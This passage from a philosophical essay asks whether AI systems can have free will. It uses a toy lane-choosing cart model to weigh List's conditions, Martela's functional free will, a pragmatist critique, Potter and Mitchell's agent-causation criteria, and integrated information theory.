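6. So N(the act occurs), by the second rule again.

For the cart, we can replace the past with the obstacle's position, the laws with the structural equations, and "nobody" with "the chooser". The conclusion is then that the output R is not up to the chooser.

Interventions suggest one way to resist the argument. Suppose N(p) means that p is true and would stay true under every intervention on the chooser's output. Step 3 is then correct, because setting the output does not move the obstacle. But step 5 is false, because with the obstacle on the left, do(C = L) breaks the chooser's own rule. An incompatibilist will answer that this is the wrong meaning of "up to", because a working chooser cannot break its own rule. If the model included the technician who sets the output, no rule would have to break, but the past would have to be different because the technician would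 have had to arrive.

Some compatibilists avoid the argument by denying that free will requires alternatives. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church. We regard this as a free choice, although Luther apparently could not have made another one. The philosopher Christian List thinks that free will does require alternatives, and that Luther could have renounced his criticism, though only by abandoning his values.

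### A fork at the coarse level

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions, which he treats as jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

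These are meant to match how courts and ordinary people use the idea. A judge who distinguishes a planned crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker does not ask whether the criminal could break the laws of nature.

The second condition seems to conflict with determinism. List replies that "possible" means different things at different levels of description. At the fine level, something is possible if the system's exact state allows it, while at the coarse level it is possible if the coarse state allows it, which many exact states may share. A system can therefore be deterministic at the fine level and have several possible futures at the coarse level.

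Suppose the cart's chooser also has a clock that counts ticks. If the chooser predicts that the cart would arrive by either lane, it outputs L when the count is even and R when it is odd.

| Fine-grained state | Coarse description | Next fine-grained state | Next coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|
| both lanes clear, clock even | comparing two good lanes | output L, clock odd | going left |
| both lanes clear, clock odd | comparing two good lanes | output R, clock even | going right |
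| left lane blocked, clock even | comparing a bad left lane with a good right lane | output R, clock odd | going right |
| left lane blocked, clock odd | comparing a bad left lane with a good right lane | output R, clock even | going right |

Write T(x) for the fine-grained state that follows x, and c(x) for the coarse description of x. The coarse states that can follow a coarse state m are

Next(m) = { c(T(x)) : c(x) = m }.

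Every fine-grained state has exactly one successor. But Next(comparing two good lanes) contains both "going left" and "going right", because the first two rows share a coarse description but have different outcomes.

The last two rows give List's view less support. When the left lane is blocked, both fine-grained states lead to the right lane, so the coarse level does not branch either. In this model, the cart has alternatives only when it has no reason to prefer one lane. The clock then determines which lane it takes, which looks more like tossing a coin than choosing.

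List would not accept that reasons remove alternatives. His friends can predict that he won't order an alcoholic drink in a restaurant, because he dislikes them, but he says that he could still order one. For the coarse level to branch here, either a few of the exact states that fit the description must lead to an alcoholic drink, or the coarse description must leave out his preferences. The second option fits his account of explanation better. In an intentional explanation, we first assume that an agent has certain options, then explain how the agent evaluates them. Likewise, the cart can go either way if we describe it only as "at the fork, comparing lanes", but this description leaves out the obstacle, which determines the lane.

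### What an intention controls

The third condition, causal control, concerns how a mental state leads to an action. According to List, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. When someone raises his arm to vote "yes", his intention to vote that way is the difference-making cause of his arm going up. The exact state of his brain is not, because a slightly different brain state could have carried the same intention and also raised his arm.

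Suppose the chooser sends its signal as a voltage, and the relay treats anything above 2.5 volts as R. On one run the voltage is 4.2. If it had not been exactly 4.2, it might have been 4.1 or 4.3, and the cart would still have gone right. So the exact voltage fails the first counterfactual, while "the chooser signals R" passes both.

This is a good reason to prefer coarse causes to fine ones, even in a fully deterministic machine, but it is not yet a reason to prefer mental causes to physical ones. "The voltage is above 2.5" is a physical description that passes both tests, and the relay's own signal passes them too. The third condition therefore depends on the first, because we must show that the coarse state is an intention before we can say that an intention controls the action.

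List's test for agency is whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent. He does not think we have such reasons for a chess program. We can say that it considers its moves and picks the best, but he finds it equally adequate to describe the program as a rule that takes each position to the next. He says the same of a thermostat. McCarthy counted a chess program that looks ahead as having free will, so he and List disagree about the standard example. Although the cart's coarse level can branch, the cart would fail List's test because a table with seven rows explains everything it does.

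### Do language-model agents already qualify?

List leaves open whether any existing AI system has free will. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, argues that some do. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his 2025 paper discusses two agents built around language models. Voyager is a real program that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik is an imaginary assassin drone. Such agents combine a language model with memory, planning and execution units, so they can set their own goals, break them into steps and adjust their tactics. Martela holds that the only workable way to explain their behaviour is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

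Martela calls this "functional" free will and distinguishes it from "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes. List would drop the distinction because it makes the functional kind sound inferior. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that machines could lack. They agree that free will is not enough for moral responsibility. Martela still expects responsibility to shift from developers towards their systems, while List says a responsible agent would also need moral cognition, which most animals largely lack.

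Research on trained networks gives some reason to doubt the strong claim that no other explanation works. Researchers traced the connections through which one path suppresses another in the Sokoban network, and this explained much of how it picks a route. Someone who assumed that the chess network wanted to win would have mispredicted its move in the puzzles where it found a winning sacrifice but played a quiet move.

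If having free will meant only that people needed to explain a system in this way, a machine could lose its free will just because research tools improved. List avoids this by treating the need for such explanations as evidence of a real capacity, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. But he then has to explain which capacity a large system has and a chess program lacks, beyond being harder to explain in other terms. Complexity alone does not seem to be enough, since a weather system is also too complex for anyone to follow in detail and nobody concludes that it chooses.

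### Missing information

Anyone who checks the clock knows which way the cart will turn when both lanes are clear, so the two possible turns may exist only for people who haven't checked it. In the Scientific American interview *Free Will Is Real*, List acknowledges that some would call coarse-level branching merely "epistemic", a result of our ignorance of the exact state. He says his book gives reasons to regard the branching as real.

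The small model supports him to some extent. Next(m) is the same set whoever calculates it, and looking at the clock does not change it. He also accepts that free choices can be predictable, so his account does not depend on anyone being surprised. But Next(m) covers all the fine-grained states that fit a given description, while the incompatibilist asked about one cart on one occasion. The clock was even on that occasion, and the cart did not control that.

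Branching is also very easy to get. If we describe the relay only as "switched on" and leave out the signal it receives, it too has two possible futures. List can exclude the relay because it is not an agent, but not because it lacks alternatives.

List has said that someone could refute him by showing that determinism at the physical level rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, tries to show this with a probabilistic model. He assumes, as he thinks List must, that higher-level properties are not identical with physical ones, that they cannot change unless something physical changes, and that sciences such as psychology need them for causal explanations.

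In the small model, suppose the clock is equally likely to be even or odd. Write m for "comparing two good lanes" and x for the exact state with an even clock. Then

P(going left | m) = 1/2, but P(going left | m, x) = P(going left | x) = 1.

Once we know x, adding m changes nothing, because the exact state determines the coarse one. List does not dispute either number. To object to List on the basis of these numbers, a critic also has to show that we should hold x fixed when we ask what the agent could have done. List holds only m fixed, and we can't decide between x and m using probability theory alone.

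Silver reviews List's use of levels and argues that some threats to free will could also come from levels above the agent. For example, each cart in a fleet might have two open lanes at its own coarse level, while a description of the whole fleet allows only one pattern of traffic. If higher levels can make branching real, they might also be able to remove it.

### Free will without consciousness

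List treats free will and consciousness as separate. Someone outside a system can describe its goals, options and control, but consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be the system. He can imagine a system that chooses without feeling anything, and another that feels but controls nothing. Most free agents may be conscious, but he sees no need to include consciousness in the definition of free will.

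*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique by two philosophers of science in Tehran, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* separates three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without a human in control at each moment |
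| Strong free will | also being able to revise ultimate goals in the light of values |
| Moral responsibility | also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on reasons |

The critics place all current AI systems at the first level and say that List's conditions describe only that level. They argue that revising ultimate goals requires caring about values, which in turn requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. They also fear that developers will excuse themselves by saying "the system decided, not us".

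The worry about excuses is reasonable, but it is a weak objection to List, who denies that free will makes a system morally responsible. A developer who quoted him would still have to explain why they were not also responsible. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List defends free will as "an emergent higher-level phenomenon", although the critics also say that he rejects emergence, the idea that new properties arise at higher levels.

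Their point about goals is harder to answer. The cart's chooser can change lanes but cannot decide that arriving no longer matters. A programmer could add a rule for revising the goal, but that rule would judge goals by a standard the programmer had also supplied. People may face the same regress, since upbringing and evolution gave them their first standards. To exclude machines without excluding people, the critics therefore rely on the claim that caring requires conscious experience. They cite studies in which people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. Those studies are evidence of how people use the term "free will", but they do not show that revising a goal requires feeling.

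### Eight criteria from biology

Some biologists want more than a useful coarse description. They ask whether a whole organism causes its actions or whether only its parts do. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) argue that the whole organism does, and they respond to three objections. The first is that the smallest physical parts fix everything at higher levels. The second is that some component inside the organism, such as one brain circuit, is the true cause. The third is that the environment alone determines what the organism does.

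They propose eight criteria, each of which is necessary and a matter of degree. The last column applies them to the cart.

| Criterion | What a system needs | The cart |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | a boundary, and work that keeps it out of equilibrium with its surroundings | has a casing and a battery, but does not maintain itself |
| Persistence | to last long enough to have effects, as organisms do by constantly rebuilding themselves | lasts as a rock does, because it is solid |
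| Endogenous activity | to start some of its actions from within | waits for the sensor |
| Holistic integration | parts that constrain one another, so that no single part determines its behaviour | sends signals one way along a chain |
| Low-level indeterminacy | a microphysical state that does not fix the next one | meets this if physics is indeterministic |
| Multiple realisability | patterns that have the same effect in many microscopic forms | treats 4.1 and 4.3 volts alike |
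| Historicity | a past that explains why it responds to patterns as it does | has one only through its programmer |
| Agent-level normativity | things that are good or bad for the system itself | has none, as arrival matters only to people |

A bacterium does much better than the cart. A well-understood pathway connects a food receptor to the flagellum that moves the cell, rather like the cart's chain from sensor to wheels. But the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how this pathway responds, so the same food signal can lead to different movements. Potter and Mitchell conclude that we should not single out the pathway as the cause of the movement.

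The fifth criterion is about fundamental physics, and it excludes agents only from a deterministic universe. Potter and Mitchell argue that quantum theory leaves the next state of any physical system partly open. If they are right, this is as true of a computer's transistors as of a brain cell. Engineers build computers so that these small variations rarely change a logical state, which is compatible with the fifth criterion. Computers have more trouble meeting the other criteria, especially integration, history and having something at stake.

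Potter and Mitchell think chance leaves some slack, which a suitably organised system can use to let higher-level patterns determine what happens. They do not claim that chance makes anyone free. Their main example is a neuron that fires whenever it receives enough signals within a short time, whatever their exact timing. But a threshold works the same way in a deterministic circuit, such as the relay with its 2.5-volt threshold. List uses the same reasoning to defend coarse causes without requiring any slack. To show that indeterminacy is necessary, Potter and Mitchell need the further premise that a whole system cannot cause anything if the exact state of its parts already fixes what happens.

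The criterion of endogenous activity matches a common complaint about AI systems, that they do nothing until someone gives them a task. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody listed in advance. The drone answers the complaint, but Potter and Mitchell ask for more than sustained activity, and the drone's internal activity does not keep it in existence as an organism's does. They also think that an agent as a whole must cause its actions to have free will, but that this is not sufficient, so a machine that met all eight criteria might still lack free will.

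### Only what exists can cause

Proponents of integrated information theory, the theory of consciousness that uses the measure Φ, object to the idea that computers can choose for a different reason. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) say that free will requires consciousness and four abilities: imagining alternatives, weighing reasons, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A driver absorbed in music on an empty road is conscious and in control of the car, but has no choice to make until they wonder whether to turn off the road. The four abilities resemble McCarthy's two-stage process, with execution added.

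Tononi and colleagues do not base their objection on determinism. They say that someone with strong reasons should make the same choice again in the same circumstances, and that genuine free will is compatible with full predictability over the few seconds of a decision. In their view, freedom requires a conscious thought of two alternatives, which they call a fork in the mind, but not two possible futures. They do think that the smallest physical units must be slightly indeterministic, and that an open long-term future matters for responsibility. They also say that List's view ties free will to unpredictability, but he explicitly denies this.

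Their argument against computers has three steps:

1. Only what exists for itself, and not merely for an observer, can properly cause anything.
2. A system exists for itself only if it is conscious, which requires that its parts form a single whole with more integrated information than any overlapping set of parts.
3. A conventional computer does not form such a whole, so it causes nothing and cannot choose.

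The third step rests on a calculation. Tononi and colleagues describe a system of four logic gates that forms a whole, and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The computer goes through the same steps as the four gates, but its integrated information as a whole is zero. Small parts of it, such as the clock and the memory registers, have some, but they would have the same amount whatever the computer simulated. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* that this holds whatever the simulated system does. According to the theory, a computer might therefore imitate a person's behaviour, possibly down to the individual neurons, without having the person's experience.

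The theory allows for conscious machines. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious, but a conventional computer would not be, regardless of its software. So two carts could run the same chooser program on different hardware, making the same predictions and comparisons, and only one might choose. McCarthy would judge whether a cart chooses by the steps of its program, while Tononi and colleagues would judge by the causal structure of its hardware.

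Most people will resist the first step of the argument. If an engineer swaps V_L and V_R, the cart changes lanes on any hardware, so on the interventionist view the predictions are causes. Tononi and colleagues can accept this result, but they would call the predictions "extrinsic" causes, which exist only relative to an observer. They would say the same of a rock that rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car. They also hold that a conscious person's neurons do not exist alongside the person, so the person, not the neurons, causes the act. Someone unwilling to accept this can keep the calculation for the 117 gates and reject the conclusion that computers cause nothing.

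### What an experiment could settle

Suppose engineers save the complete state of a computer that runs a language-model agent, then restart it from that state a thousand times with the same inputs. If the machine is deterministic, the agent does the same thing every time. Now suppose they keep the agent's goals, beliefs and options the same, as far as anyone can tell, but vary small details such as the clock. If the agent sometimes acts differently, then more than one action is possible at the coarse level, where the agent is described only by its goals, beliefs and options. Incompatibilists and List can accept both results, but incompatibilists will point to the first to argue that the agent has no real alternatives, while List will point to the second to argue that it does.

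| Position | Premise it needs | What an experiment could show |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibilists | an agent can do only what the exact past and the laws allow | whether the machine is deterministic, but not whether "can" has this meaning |
| List | an agent can do whatever its state at the level of agency leaves open | whether goals and beliefs control its behaviour better than finer variables do |
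| The Tehran critics | free will requires revising ultimate goals, which takes conscious experience | whether a system revises its goals, but not whether it feels anything |
| Potter and Mitchell | a whole system causes its acts only if the exact state of its parts leaves something open | how far activity starts inside it and depends on all its parts |
| Tononi and colleagues | only what exists for itself can cause | whether consciousness in people goes with high integrated information |

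Tononi and colleagues propose a set of experiments on people in which the same hand movement has four different origins. It can come from a tendon tap that triggers a reflex, a magnetic pulse to the brain, an urge to move, or a decision about which charity should receive a donation. The theory predicts that the causes of the last two movements lie within the region of the brain that supports consciousness, and that the charity decision has the largest and strongest causal structure. The theory's account of where voluntary movements begin would gain support if these predictions held, and the theory would lose support if they failed. But someone could accept that account and still think that an unconscious machine can cause things.

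*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) predicts that the dispute over machine consciousness will depend on how well each theory explains human experience, not on more sophisticated AI. Asking a machine whether it felt free to choose would not help because, if the theory is right, a computer that simulated a person closely enough would give the same answer as the person, even though the answer would be true only for the person.
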